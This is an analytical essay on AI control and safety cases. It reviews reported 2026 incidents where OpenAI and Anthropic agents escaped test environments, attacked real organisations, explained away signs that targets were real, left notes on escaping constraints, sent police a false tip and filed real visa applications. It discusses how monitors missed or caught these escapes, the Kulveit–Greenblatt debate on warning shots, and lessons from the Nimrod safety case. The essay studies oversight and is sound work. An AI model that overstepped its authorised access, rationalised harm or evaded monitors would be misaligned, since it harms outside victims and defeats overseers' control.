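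That is a large reduction, but a model gets many chances in a hacking test. In another experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets 56% of the time on the hardest tasks without the usual safeguards. A hundredfold reduction would leave 0.56%. At that rate, a single try at each of the 198 tasks, out of 898, that OpenAI's models had never solved in the original test would still produce about one attack for other safeguards to stop. This is only a rough illustration because it combines figures from two different experiments.

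Outsiders can't fully check why nobody acted earlier. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI limited their review to events between 7 and 13 July. That period includes the failed repair and the attack on Hugging Face but not the sighting in May or the alert in June, so the public account of those missed chances comes mainly from OpenAI.

### Anthropic's tests that were online

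OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Within two days it found three break-ins at real organisations, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Both Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had wrongly believed that the models had no internet access.

Mythos 5 caused the widest damage. It published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems and got into a security company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target in its exercise, even though it had identified the company as real. An internal research model broke into another organisation and stopped after identifying that it wasn't in a simulation. It may have stopped by chance, because it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from points in the record.

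The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so Anthropic had gone about three months without noticing. The two affected organisations that it managed to contact hadn't noticed either. Anthropic didn't find the fourth incident, the one from January involving an early version of Opus 4.6, until August. Its first search had relied on an AI agent to pick out the relevant records quickly, and the agent missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic was therefore wrong about both the isolation of its tests and the completeness of its search, because it didn't know which of its models could reach the internet.

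The much larger search that followed was more reassuring, because it found the four known incidents again and nothing else as bad.

Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July it said that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. After a fuller investigation, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and were reckless about the harm they might do. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Disconnecting the tests from the internet would solve most of the problem if the models were merely misinformed. But if they are inclined to explain away warnings, they might do so whenever a warning would stop them from finishing a task, although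 Anthropic thinks this is unlikely in ordinary use.

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first signs of trouble. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. By the end of August, the tests and most of the training had resumed with a new monitor that can block an action before it happens. METR has since agreed to investigate. The pauses did not affect customers' use of the released models, which have safeguards that the tests lacked.

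A separate incident shows that closing off the tests wouldn't have been enough. On 4 August, UK AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of AISI's own tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so no barrier had failed.

Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the set-up of the test environment. Since April it had moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and its product teams had stopped developing most new features. But in this effort it overlooked tests, especially those run by outside partners. OpenAI had similarly put its monitors elsewhere. Both companies protected the work they thought was dangerous and left fewer safeguards on the tests that encouraged their models to attack things.

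### The escape in September

OpenAI spent much of August strengthening its research environments. Among other changes, it designed new controls so that a single breach wouldn't be enough for a model to reach the internet. In September, a model in training still reached the internet by using a configuration error. This time, according to Business Today, a monitor flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and an employee began investigating three minutes later.

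The incident therefore reflects badly on OpenAI's containment but well on its monitoring. The company had just paused some of its most important training to improve both. The improved barriers failed within weeks, but OpenAI noticed within minutes, whereas in the summer it had taken 54 days to understand the problem.

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again, for 11 days, and used teams of AI agents to look for other ways out. The agents found several, including some that led to the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its restrictions on internet access and resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a company statement that OpenAI had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This doesn't rule out routes that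 are difficult to exploit, and each new model will be better able to exploit those.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. By late October, OpenAI had also notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so the famous incidents weren't the only ones, though the count doesn't measure how serious each case was.

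### Why a successful replay is weak evidence

In October OpenAI reported that when it ran its new monitors on the recorded activity from July, they raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. The company believed this would have given staff time to intervene, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

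The replay shows that OpenAI has closed a gap it knew about. It is much weaker evidence about the next incident, because OpenAI had already used what it learned from investigating the breach to make its monitoring better at recognising this kind of behaviour. The replay therefore didn't test the monitoring on withheld attacks, and it covered only one incident. OpenAI warned in August that "future incidents may not resemble this one."

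The replay also can't show how agents would react to the monitors. It applies the monitors to behaviour recorded in July, when the agents were working without them. A model that knew about the monitors might have behaved differently. OpenAI's earlier check of its long-horizon model was better in this respect because the model acted afresh each time, although it too faced only situations that had already gone wrong.

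Finally, somebody has to respond to an alarm by stopping the work, and the alert in June did not lead anyone to do so. Anthropic had a similar problem when it reviewed its training environments in the spring. Its monitors correctly flagged some flawed environments, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms. A replay tests the monitor, but not whether a tired employee who has seen 20 false alarms that week would act on its alert.

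Anthropic tested some new monitors by replaying its own incidents, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 case, the most serious of the four. The monitors read the model's reasoning and, because of it, treated the attack as part of a simulation. This failed replay is more informative than a successful one because it proves that the monitors have a specific weakness, while a success couldn't rule out others. Anthropic's live blocking monitors did catch the behaviour reliably.

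The September escape is better evidence for OpenAI than the replay, because it was a new event and the monitor caught it as it happened. But it is only one case, and under the formula Littlewood and Strigini used for track records, one success in one attempt gives a two-thirds chance of success next time. Even that may be too high, because the record might not include escapes that the monitors missed.

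### Astra released and its successor withheld

On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its new Astra models had reached the Critical level of hacking ability, the highest in its framework. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* reports that OpenAI paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models because of its hacking ability.

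On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power for investigating the breach alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, and the delays to research may have cost far more. The new monitoring also uses about 20% as much computing power as what it monitors. That is a continuing expense, so managers will have a reason to cut back on it once they think less about what happened in July.

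On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and said it would release the model anyway because its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". AFP reported that the release began two days later. At first, only a small group of testers would get Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. For everyone else, OpenAI relied on the model's refusals, on filters against misuse, and on a monitor that stops actions the user may not have authorised.

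Part of OpenAI's evidence was the experiment in which Sol went after forbidden targets 56% of the time and Astra never did. The difference is large, and OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. But OpenAI had built the experiment from the Hugging Face incident, so it has some of the replay's weakness, in that a model can learn not to repeat a well-known mistake and still make others.

Four weeks later, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra's public release, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had just praised the previous Astra for staying within its scope, so evidence about one model evidently didn't carry over to the next.

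OpenAI seems to have decided that control wasn't a good enough substitute for alignment in a product for the public. It had already installed monitors for GPT-6.1 Astra and could have argued that they would stop the model whenever it overstepped. The account of OpenAI's reasons is second-hand, and commercial or technical considerations may also have played a part.

### Containment failures, not proven scheming

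Most of the models in these incidents seem to have been trying too hard to follow instructions rather than pursuing hidden goals. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and 93% of the tasks they discussed with each other were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Many had already obtained the answer they needed by cheating, but continued because they had read that the test would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version had no such check, and the hacking did not improve their scores.

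OpenAI also found that one of the training runs behind the main model had rewarded agents for probing their surroundings, so the company had partly taught them this behavior. Some agents refused to join in when they saw what the others were doing. At Anthropic, each incident involved a single model working on its assigned task, and the company found no attempt to hide the evidence.

According to Transformer, Reuters reported that a model in use inside OpenAI had left instructions, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could free themselves from the company's constraints. Of the year's incidents, this one most resembles scheming. But a model trying to finish a long task may leave notes about every obstacle it meets, and a few lines of a news report aren't enough to tell whether the model was scheming or just keeping such notes.

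The incidents are therefore poor evidence of how well monitors would catch a model that was trying to deceive them, but much better evidence about containment, because a closed environment is supposed to contain a model regardless of its motives. If models that made little effort to hide could get out, a scheming model with the same abilities could too, and it would probably be harder to notice afterwards.

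These cases also show where control claims are likely to fail in practice. Safeguards were missing, wrongly set up or ignored. Anthropic, for example, had failed to run the filters on its contractors' conversations. No developer measured a low miss rate and then discovered that the true rate was higher. A better red team might have found some of the holes in the closed environments, but it couldn't have made anyone act on the June alert.

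### Which decisions fit the licensing effect

The table sorts the main decisions by whether they suggest that confidence in safeguards led a company to take a risk it would otherwise have avoided.

| Decision | Licensing? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies ran hacking tests without their usual safeguards | Fits | They accepted this because they believed the environments were closed |
| OpenAI restarted its tests on 8 July | Fits | It trusted a repair that failed the same day |
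| OpenAI restored its long-horizon model | Fits | New monitoring was a condition of restoring access |
| OpenAI resumed training on 1 October | Fits | It judged that its defences were now good enough |
| OpenAI released Astra | Fits in part | It relied on safeguards to release its most dangerous model yet, but restricted the riskiest abilities |
| OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August | Counts against | It held the model back before the model had caused any known incident |
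| OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra | Counts against | It had monitors that it could have used to justify a release |
| Both companies paused work after incidents | Cannot tell | A pause is consistent with both caution and earlier overconfidence |
| Anthropic kept its released models available | Cannot tell | It may have trusted its safeguards, or may have continued for commercial reasons |

A decision can be consistent with licensing without being a bad one. OpenAI restored its long-horizon model to a limited group, under closer supervision than before, and several weeks passed without serious trouble. The restart on 8 July is also consistent with licensing, and it led directly to the breach. Unlike in the first case, when OpenAI knew what had gone wrong and had tested its remedy, the people in charge of the July restart didn't understand how badly containment had already failed, although another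 team had seen agents reach the internet in May.

The pauses are the hardest to interpret. They may show both that licensing had been happening and that the two companies were willing to reverse it. If a company stops work when it loses confidence in a safeguard, that confidence was probably one of its reasons for doing the work. So although a reckless company wouldn't have stopped, the pauses aren't clear evidence against licensing. OpenAI's motives in August are especially unclear. It cited both the breach and Astra's abilities, and told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

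The case that control measures license more risk is strongest for the hacking tests. Anthropic says that running a model without its normal safeguards is safe only if the environment contains the model. Trust in containment made it acceptable to remove the other safeguards, and when containment failed, the models had access to real targets and little to stop them.

Even in this case, nobody observed what OpenAI would have done if it had doubted its closed environment. It might have cancelled the test, and Hugging Face would not have been breached. It might have kept its ordinary safeguards on, which would probably have prevented the breach but revealed less about what the models could do. Or it might have decided that it had to measure those abilities despite the risk, and run the same test behind a barrier it knew was weak. If OpenAI would have taken either of the first two options, misplaced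 confidence caused the breach. If it would have taken the third, the agents would have attacked anyway, though staff who distrusted the barrier might have watched it more closely and taken the warning in May seriously.

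## Whether control removes useful warnings

The attack on Hugging Face harmed a company outside OpenAI, but it also alarmed lawmakers. Better safeguards would have prevented both the harm and the alarm. Some critics think losing the alarm could matter more than preventing the harm, because frightened people may demand protection against later, more dangerous systems.

### Kulveit's argument

The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit made this case in March 2025, in *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk*. If alignment is going reasonably well, he argues, control makes little difference. If alignment is failing, control may make a catastrophe more likely. In simplified form, his reasoning is:

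1. Society already resists takeover by any single agent. An AI system would find it hard to overthrow the Chinese government, for example.
2. So in most cases where control would stop a misaligned AI, society would have stopped it anyway, after a moderate amount of damage.
3. That damage would be a "warning shot", which would make serious action against the danger more likely.
4. Control prevents the damage, so the public gets no warning.
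5. The company knows what nearly happened, but a full account could threaten its survival. It will probably say something bland, such as "our safety systems performed as designed".
6. Models keep improving, and the first failure the public sees comes from a system that may be too strong to stop.

Kulveit says the argument isn't conclusive and is mostly a guess about what will happen. He doesn't object to every kind of containment, since barriers based on formal methods or theory have a better chance of holding against stronger systems. He also doubts that developers can get useful alignment research from misaligned models. If he is wrong about that, the research might be worth more than the lost warnings.

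He compares control to a dam that holds back the floods that come every ten years or so, but not the fifty-year flood. People feel safe and build houses near the water, so the big flood does more damage than it would have without the dam. Their confidence could last a long time, because there is a 55% chance that no fifty-year flood arrives in any given 30-year period, and most towns would take 30 years without a flood as proof that the dam works.

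A critic in the discussion replied that some houses already stand by the river, and that it seems "naïvely evil" to leave them unprotected because other people might later build there. The critic also distrusted plans that depend on predicting other people's mistakes, because it is easy to fool oneself with them. Kulveit said he wasn't advocating that anyone deliberately create warnings. The critic answered that Kulveit was still advocating not preventing them. This objection is serious against any company that would switch off a monitor to alarm the public, but weaker against a researcher who reads Kulveit and decides to work on something other than control.

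### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research called the problem "a live concern" but doubted that it made control harmful overall. He expected a company that looks for bad behaviour to find more evidence of it. He thought it would be surprising if the better strategy were to avoid looking, let the AI succeed at something large, and hope that this alarmed people without making a catastrophe much more likely.

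Greenblatt asked Kulveit for examples of events that control would prevent, that would provoke a strong response to misalignment, and that would be safe enough for the warning to be worth the danger. The clearest case Greenblatt could think of was a weak AI system that escapes and tries to gain power with almost no chance of success. It would also have to cause such obvious damage that people reacted much more strongly than if the company had caught it escaping. He thought this was unlikely, because a system that wants power does better to stay hidden until it can win.

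He expected such a system to run unauthorised copies of itself inside the company, sabotage research or the training of later models, manipulate people, or escape and wait. He thought only an escape might cause a much bigger reaction if people caught it late. Outsiders would have no chance of seeing the rest, so only the company could catch them. Even an escape could easily go unnoticed. Some control methods also look for misbehaviour that has already happened, which provides evidence without removing a warning.

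Greenblatt had other reasons to support control. An unauthorised copy of an AI with wide permissions and much of a company's computing power could do damage that ongoing alignment research couldn't repair. He also hoped that developers could get useful work from schemers, or catch them often enough to understand what had gone wrong. He would be much less enthusiastic about control if its only benefit were evidence.

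Greenblatt then asked whether Kulveit would want companies to publish very powerful models for anyone to run, since this would produce even more visible accidents than an occasional escape. He thought someone could coherently favour this, but expected it to kill many people and make it harder to slow AI development. Kulveit's argument has a gap here, since it doesn't specify how much harm a warning is worth.

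### Who holds the evidence

Kulveit answered that evidence held by a company's safety team is very different from evidence held by the public. He said that in aviation, governments regulated effectively only after fatal accidents, even when experts already knew about the underlying problems. When only the industry knew about a problem, some companies fixed it and others ignored it.

He also mentioned Sydney, the persona of a Microsoft chatbot that unsettled people in 2023 and attracted supporters who wanted to "free" it. He guessed that proper control would have prevented the episode. Greenblatt agreed, but didn't think Sydney had done much to motivate society. He also didn't expect more incidents like it.

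This dispute stems from a disagreement about which accidents to expect. Kulveit expects accidents to range fairly smoothly from small to large, because even clever systems will make mistakes when they try to hide. If so, control would remove the small and medium accidents and leave the worst. Greenblatt doesn't expect public accidents, especially deadly ones, until it is too late to benefit from them. Another participant thinks society will ignore strange incidents and respond only when large numbers of people lose their jobs. If so, control would have few useful warnings to remove.

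Kulveit asked whether any company would shut down after catching its new model sabotaging its work, and he expected the answer to be no. In 2024, Buck Shlegeris had discussed the milder question of whether catching a model trying to escape would persuade its developers to stop using it. Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed* calls the policy of doing so "catch-then-shut-down". It says developers would plausibly adopt the policy, and admits that asking for it might seem an absurdly weak demand.

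Shlegeris was less sure that they would follow it. In a later post for Redwood Research, he warned that developers might knowingly keep using a scheming model even when this was unjustified, though they might also put a far larger share of their resources into reducing the danger. Managers would have to weigh one alarming record against a model that does valuable work every day, and they could dismiss the record as a fluke. If people who have all the evidence can reason this way, a brief public statement is unlikely to persuade those who have seen less.

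This supports Kulveit's doubts about companies, but Shlegeris draws a different conclusion. Since a model might stay in use after being caught, he wants developers to prepare safeguards for that period.

### How people responded in 2026

The Hugging Face breach closely resembled the event Greenblatt had thought unlikely. The agents were far too weak to take over anything, and they caused visible damage that ordinary safeguards would probably have prevented. OpenAI disclosed its agents' role on 21 July. Two days later, members of Congress proposed a law allowing the government to shut down or restrict risky AI models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

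More pressure followed after Anthropic disclosed its own break-ins. On 10 August, 29 lawmakers wrote to OpenAI and 22 to Anthropic, according to The Star's *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026). The same day, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led a letter calling for hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. The letter, which his office announced in *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026), said Congress had "completely failed to respond" to the dangers of AI.

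Moderate accidents did alarm politicians, as Kulveit predicted, but had produced little binding law by the end of the year. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in committee in late November. The bill's definition of an incident leaves out structured testing, so it might not cover a breach like the one that inspired it. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord that companies signed with President Trump as voluntary, and says new legislation will probably be hard to pass.

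Voters may have been more worried than these results suggest. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. But the question combined the two subjects, and people may object to a data centre near their home without having heard of Hugging Face.

Some of the year's strongest reactions came without a public accident. In June, Amazon privately told the government about a problem with Anthropic's models. The government ran its own tests and imposed sweeping export controls, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). In September, sources told Semafor that the resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had largely motivated a bipartisan Senate safety bill, as LaCasse notes in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress'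 AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

These cases count against the idea that governments act only after visible damage. However, Amazon's concerns were about a model's safeguards, not misalignment, and no company volunteered bad news about its own model in either case. Kulveit's doubt was about companies that would have to do so.

In October, Anthropic voluntarily disclosed that a search of its own records had found Claude using several outside websites in ways nobody intended. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a model that was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications over two separate months. *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* (Ghaffary) reports another case, in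 which a Claude model sent police a false tip about a homicide.

The State Department processed none of the applications, and Anthropic said the cases it had identified had "minimal real-world impact". Even so, on the day Anthropic published its report, a White House task force said AI companies must disclose and fix such incidents. The task force's statement specified no penalties, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). Greenblatt can fairly cite this case, because a company looked for misbehaviour, reported it, and got a quick response even though the incident was almost harmless. But the model had already reached government systems, so this wasn't an attempt that safeguards had stopped.

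The September escape at OpenAI came closer, because a monitor caught it quickly and the company disclosed it and paused training. That is a stronger reaction than Kulveit expected from a company that catches its own model. But OpenAI had been under intense scrutiny since July, so its openness may have resulted from the earlier public accident.

Attempts that never left a company have drawn little public response because the public hears about few of them. In a letter of 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic hadn't told him how many times in the past year a model used internally had acted outside its authorised environment, or whether the company had disclosed any such events. Anthropic's silence doesn't mean there were many, but lawmakers couldn't react to any that did occur, however serious.

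The 2026 cases also support Greenblatt's warning that harm can go unseen. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that two of Claude's victims learned of the break-ins only from Anthropic. Without Anthropic's search, these break-ins might never have served as a warning to anyone. But Anthropic searched only after a public accident at another company prompted it to, and Casar saw no sign that Anthropic's own systems would otherwise have caught the break-ins.

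### Anthropic's letter to Congress

Anthropic answered the lawmakers by letter on 24 August. It wrote that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", according to a critic's list that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

A week later, Anthropic publicly gave a different account, blaming a failure of operational security and "two alignment issues": motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It said it had described both tendencies in documents about earlier models. By 9 September it was blaming the models' "biased reasoning" and "recklessness", according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*.

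The original wording may be defensible if "misaligned goals" means hidden goals, since the models were pursuing their assigned tasks. But a lawmaker could easily have concluded from it that fixing the network settings would solve the whole problem.

The letter also contained evidence against its conclusion. Casar quoted the company's admission in the letter that Mythos 5 had recognised that publishing its software would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, and had then convinced itself that they weren't. He called the company's response insufficient, partly because it had withheld the logs that would let outsiders check its claims. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later agreed that the letter was one of several things that "could have been handled better".

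This episode resembles the bland reporting that Kulveit predicted, even though the models had harmed outsiders and much of the evidence was public. A company that had stopped an attempt completely could describe it even more freely, because no victim could contradict it. However, Anthropic published a franker account within a week.

### Why disclosure matters most

Kulveit and Greenblatt both want the world to learn about misaligned models in time, but they disagree about what will happen after a company catches one. Kulveit expects the evidence to stay inside the company or come out in a form that alarms nobody, while Greenblatt expects that catching a misaligned model will make a useful response more likely.

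An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a weak AI system attempts something harmful. Without control, there is a 1% chance that the attempt causes a catastrophe. If it doesn't, a stronger system later has a 20% chance of causing one, or 10% if society has made serious reforms by then. A visible accident leads to reforms 40% of the time. If the company stops the attempt, a full account of it leads to reforms 20% of the time, and a bland statement never does.

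| What happens to the first attempt | Total chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No control, and the public notices | 16.8% |
| No control, and nobody notices | 20.8% |
| Control stops it, and the company gives a full account | 18% |
| Control stops it, and the company issues a bland statement | 20% |

If the company issues only a bland statement after catching an attempt, control raises the total risk whenever the public would have noticed more than about 20% of uncontrolled attempts. If it gives a full account, the threshold is about 70%. In the summer of 2026, one victim that we know of, Hugging Face, noticed the intrusion and two didn't. Three cases are far too few to estimate a rate, but a rate of one in three would fall between the two thresholds. Control would then reduce the risk if companies fully disclosed the attempts they caught, and increase it if they issued only bland statements.

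The example counts only catastrophes, so it ignores the harm smaller accidents do to their victims. It also assumes that control has no effect on the stronger system. If control reduced the later danger only from 20% to 19%, it would be worthwhile at that rate even if the company disclosed nothing. But if confidence in control led companies to build the stronger system sooner or trust it with more, as people build behind Kulveit's dam, even full disclosure might not offset the added danger.

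## Checks against reading too much into a control claim

People who read a company's safety claims uncritically can be misled even if the company discloses everything. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, an ageing British patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. About 18 months earlier, the people who prepared the Ministry of Defence's safety case for the Nimrod had concluded that the aircraft was safe. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official Nimrod Review (2009), found that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

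### How the Nimrod's safety case went wrong

The Nimrod safety case had enough time and money. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the Review's figures, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. But the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

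Because of this assumption, they searched old design records for proof that the aircraft was safe instead of looking for gaps in its safety, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. Any aircraft with a long history will have plenty of reassuring documents, whether or not it is dangerous, so finding them proved little.

The 30 years of flying were also weaker evidence than they seemed. In *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, a speech published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, Haddon-Cave said that fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s hadn't alarmed anyone. From the late 1990s the air force flew the Nimrods more heavily, while the ministry repeatedly postponed their retirement. By Littlewood and Strigini's reasoning, a perfect 30-year record gives only about even odds of another perfect 30 years, and only if the aircraft and the way they are used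 stay the same.

The readers of the safety case could have caught these mistakes, but neither the ministry nor QinetiQ, a defence company also involved in the process, asked intelligent questions about it. Haddon-Cave (2017) later listed the faults of military safety cases, including excessive length, obscure language, too little input from the people who operated the equipment, and audits that checked only the process. Such an audit can confirm that the paperwork is complete without establishing whether the aircraft might catch fire. He recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", which would at least remind the people writing them to look for danger.

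The Nimrod is mainly an example of false security. The air force was already flying the aircraft and would probably have continued without the safety case, so the harm came from risks that nobody fixed. A developer's control claim can leave risks unfixed too, but it can also persuade managers to approve a use they would otherwise have refused.

Some critics think the problem is wider than one bad safety case. Sujan and colleagues (2016) note the criticism that poor safety cases have contributed to accidents by encouraging a tick-box approach, and cite studies that found little evidence that safety cases help regulators. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* objects that critics focus too much on the Nimrod, and that it is hard to prove a safety case prevented an accident. The Nimrod shows how much harm a bad safety case can do, but one failure can't show how often safety cases fail. Five checks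 would make a similar failure less likely with a control claim, though a company can turn any of them into more paperwork.

### Limit the claim to what the evidence covers

A control claim should name the model, what people use it for, and what it can access, so that readers don't apply a good test result to a situation nobody tested. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 report made claims only about Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. Readers could therefore tell that those claims did not cover the stronger Claude Mythos Preview.

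Even this limit is less precise than it looks, because a model that is worse at most tasks might still be better at hiding sabotage. A limit also has little effect if it appears only in a footnote while the summary that managers read describes the model as safe. It has no effect if the company uses an uncovered model anyway, so the company also needs a rule against any use that no current claim covers.

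A developer's control claim about its own offices may not apply to its customers' offices. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, imagine a company called RobotCorp that wants a general-purpose AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. RobotCorp has to consider whether the agent might be scheming. They conclude that customers like RobotCorp would benefit from "component safety cases", arguments about the model itself that customers could build into their own control arguments. Developers don't currently provide these.

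Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro was a possible component of RobotCorp's safety case, and its availability was one reason for choosing to study scheming. It is formally an inability case, but its reliance on ordinary oversight makes it partly a control case. If RobotCorp used the same model, it could reuse the results of the stealth tests but not the assumption about oversight, because its own engineers would be reviewing the code. Similarly, a brake manufacturer can tell a carmaker how much force its brakes apply, but the carmaker still has to show that the car stops in time. A reusable safety argument should therefore state which parts the customer must supply.

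### End the claim when something changes

A control claim should expire when the model, its use or its access changes. Otherwise the company can keep relying on evidence about a system it no longer runs, as the ministry did when it flew older Nimrods harder than before.

An expiry date alone isn't enough, because the pace of AI progress can change. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR found that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023. A control claim that expires after 12 months may now have to cover twice as much progress as before. A date is still useful as a backstop, because a company might not notice a gradual change in how its staff use a model.

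Expiry becomes a formality if managers renew claims automatically, much as the ministry kept postponing the Nimrod's retirement. Managers can also argue about whether the condition has been met. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports, for example, that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably but hadn't yet doubled the pace. In the private version of the same report, Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup just below twofold, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

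If a control claim expired when AI doubled the speed of research, a company could keep the claim in force at an estimated speed-up of 1.97 times, even though nobody can measure the speed-up accurately enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03. It would be safer for the claim to expire once the company can no longer rule out a doubling.

### Publish the doubts

The Nimrod's safety case was a search for reasons to believe the aircraft was safe. A company that publishes a list of defeaters has to look for reasons it might be wrong, and outsiders can add any it has missed.

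A list is useful only if the people making the decision understand it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues worry that safety documents are no longer proof that anyone understands what they say, because companies are under pressure to move quickly and AI can write coherent-looking text that no person has thought through. They propose that the decision-maker write a short statement of what they understand, what they don't, and whether the gaps matter. The decision-maker would also have to show that they can explain the safety argument, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. For example, an examiner might ask a manager what would happen if the monitor stopped working for a day. A manager who can't answer probably shouldn't approve a deployment that depends on the monitor.

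They also ask authors to identify "felicitous falsehoods", simplifications that are false but close enough to the truth for the decision at hand. For example, a control claim might rest on the assumption that the red team attacks as well as the model could. This may be close enough for a weak model that drafts documents, but not for a strong one that changes live systems.

Applying the method to RobotCorp, an imaginary company, changed the company's safety argument, its system and even its decision. But no decision-maker has yet taken the tests of understanding, so there is no evidence that the tests would expose a manager who had merely memorised the right answers.

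A company can make a list of defeaters useless by including dozens of vague ones, such as "the red team may be incomplete". A useful entry states what evidence would settle the doubt, who must find it, and what the company will do if the doubt proves right. If publishing an entry would help an attacker, the company can publish a general description and give the details to outside reviewers.

### Decide the response before seeing the result

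When a test goes badly, the people who want to deploy have a strong reason to find fault with the test. Deciding in advance what a bad result will mean makes it harder for them to explain it away. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* recommends that government agencies state the results they expect from control evaluations and then compare them with the actual results. Agencies would first use a model where mistakes matter little, and test any worrying behaviour further before giving the model more important work.

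The proposal also has a way to enforce this. A developer that builds a prototype for the government would receive the larger production contract only if it met the agreed standards. The government would decide whether it had met them, so the developer couldn't save the contract by reinterpreting a failed test.

Repeated testing can let an inadequate safeguard pass by luck. If the safeguard has a 20% chance of passing each test, and the company retests it unchanged after each failure, it has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five independent tests. A failure should therefore stand until the company has found and fixed the cause, and the next test should use new attacks.

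The response to a caught attempt also has to cover the model's earlier work. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues examine RobotCorp's plan to withdraw its agent, including the delay between detection and response, the growth of AI abilities while the claim is in force, and the code already in products the company has sold. If RobotCorp updates its robots every week and takes five weeks to catch the agent, up to five updates may contain sabotage even after it switches the agent off. RobotCorp would have to decide beforehand whether to recall those robots, because once it had caught the agent, a recall would be expensive and managers would be tempted to assume that the earlier code was fine.

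### Give outsiders enough access to disagree

Reviewers can correct a company only if they can find its mistakes and are free to publish them. METR could do both in November 2026, when it drew on Anthropic's private data and wrote that the company might already have crossed its own early warning threshold. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI went further and announced embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a company for weeks or months.

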